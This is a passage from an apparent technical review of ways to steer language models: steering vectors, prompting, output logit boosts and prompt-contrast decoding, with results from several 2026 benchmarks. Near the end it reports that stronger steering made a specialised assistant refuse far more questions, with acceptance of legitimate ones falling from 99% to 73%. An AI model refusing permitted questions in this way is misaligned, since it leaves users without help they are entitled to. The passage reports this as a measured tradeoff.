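A vector trained on one replacement did not work well for others. The vector from "treasury" to "bank" reliably changed sentences that led to "treasury", but in sentences that led to "lender" or "branch", the output shifted to some other neighbouring word. Averaging the vectors for five replaced words raised the score to 0.79 for those words. The score was 0.59 for related words that Wang and colleagues had not used to build the averaged vector, such as "remorse" for the target "guilt".

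This is evidence that hidden-state steering generalises across related words, but it doesn't directly test the claim about unlisted words. The held-out words here are ones that the vector should remove, whereas Yang and Klein counted words that steering should bring in. Wang and colleagues' scores don't show how often a push toward "bank" made "mortgage" or "deposit" appear.

The study also omits an obvious baseline, which is to raise the logit of "bank" and lower that of "treasury" at the output. This fixed bias would need no clues or training, and it might also be precise, since a moderate boost has little effect in an unrelated sentence. But it could not distinguish a river bank from a financial one, and a vector in the middle layers ought to have an advantage there.

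*Small Vectors, Big Effects* found that a vector added at the last layer behaves like token substitution, because no later layer can adapt its effect to the text. In one model, the vector worked mainly by making "Step" more likely as the first token of an answer. Starting the answer with "Step" gave better results than using the vector, probably because the vector also affected every later token.

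### Prompting and the missing comparison

Prompting has been hard to beat on the broader benchmarks. *AxBench* tested how well various methods could make Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters express a given concept, and prompting outperformed every existing method that changes hidden states. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) suggest this is because a prompt changes the hidden states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while a typical steering vector changes them about equally everywhere. They trained small models to predict from the hidden state how strongly a prompt would have changed it at each token. Steering with those predictions compared well with prompting on *AxBench*.

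The vector can also pick up unintended content. If the example texts for joy are mostly about holidays, the vector will carry some holiday vocabulary too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this by planting an irrelevant topic in the training examples, which made ordinary steering 46% less effective. A method that keeps only the directions specific to the target became 12% less effective. In conversations of several turns, that method matched a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation), while other steering methods drifted. The planted topic matters for the claim about unlisted words because it shows that new vocabulary in a steered text may come from an accident of the examples and have no connection with the target.

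*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden-state steering on more practical tasks, such as deciding whether to use a software tool or ask the user for missing details. With Qwen 3 8B, one steering method made the right decision slightly more often than prompting did, 42.0% of the time against 40.5%, but it succeeded in the follow-up less often, 16.3% against 24.5%. Across all three models, prompting did better than every steering method at following instructions and at follow-up success.

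These benchmarks don't test methods that boost tokens at the output. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) excludes them by definition, since it counts only prompts and changes to the hidden states as steering methods. The omission matters for tasks such as RealControlBench's instruction to write without commas. A steering vector for that instruction has to be learned from examples, while weighted decoding can guarantee the result by giving every token that contains a comma a multiplier of zero.

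Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, have the opposite gap, with a strong output method and no hidden-state method in their main results. They run the model twice for each token, once with the user's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". The software then exaggerates the difference between the two sets of logits:

z_new(w) = z_prompt(w) + α (z_prompt(w) − z_default(w))

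Suppose a prompt about space raises the logit of "rocket" from 1.0 to 2.0 and lowers that of "house" from 3.0 to 2.5. With α = 1, the new logits are 3.0 for "rocket" and 2.0 for "house". "Rocket" doesn't have to be on a target list, because its weight comes from the prompt's effect on the model and changes with the text so far. The method adjusts the output logits using information from the hidden states.

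Dong and colleagues tried this on five instruction-following models. With α = 1, Llama 3.1 8B followed 80.3% of a set of strict instructions, compared with 71.8% under the prompt alone. When they asked the models to write like people of particular ages, the texts tended to be too advanced. Setting α = 2 reduced the average gap from the target school grade by 47% in one model and by 10% to 25% in the other four.

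Stronger prompts also had drawbacks. In a test of specialised assistants, Llama's refusals of questions outside its field rose from 18% to 61% at α = 1, but the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 99% to 73%. Acceptance fell in all five models. Dong and colleagues did not test topics with a held-out word list, so it is still unknown how many related words the method would add to a passage about space.
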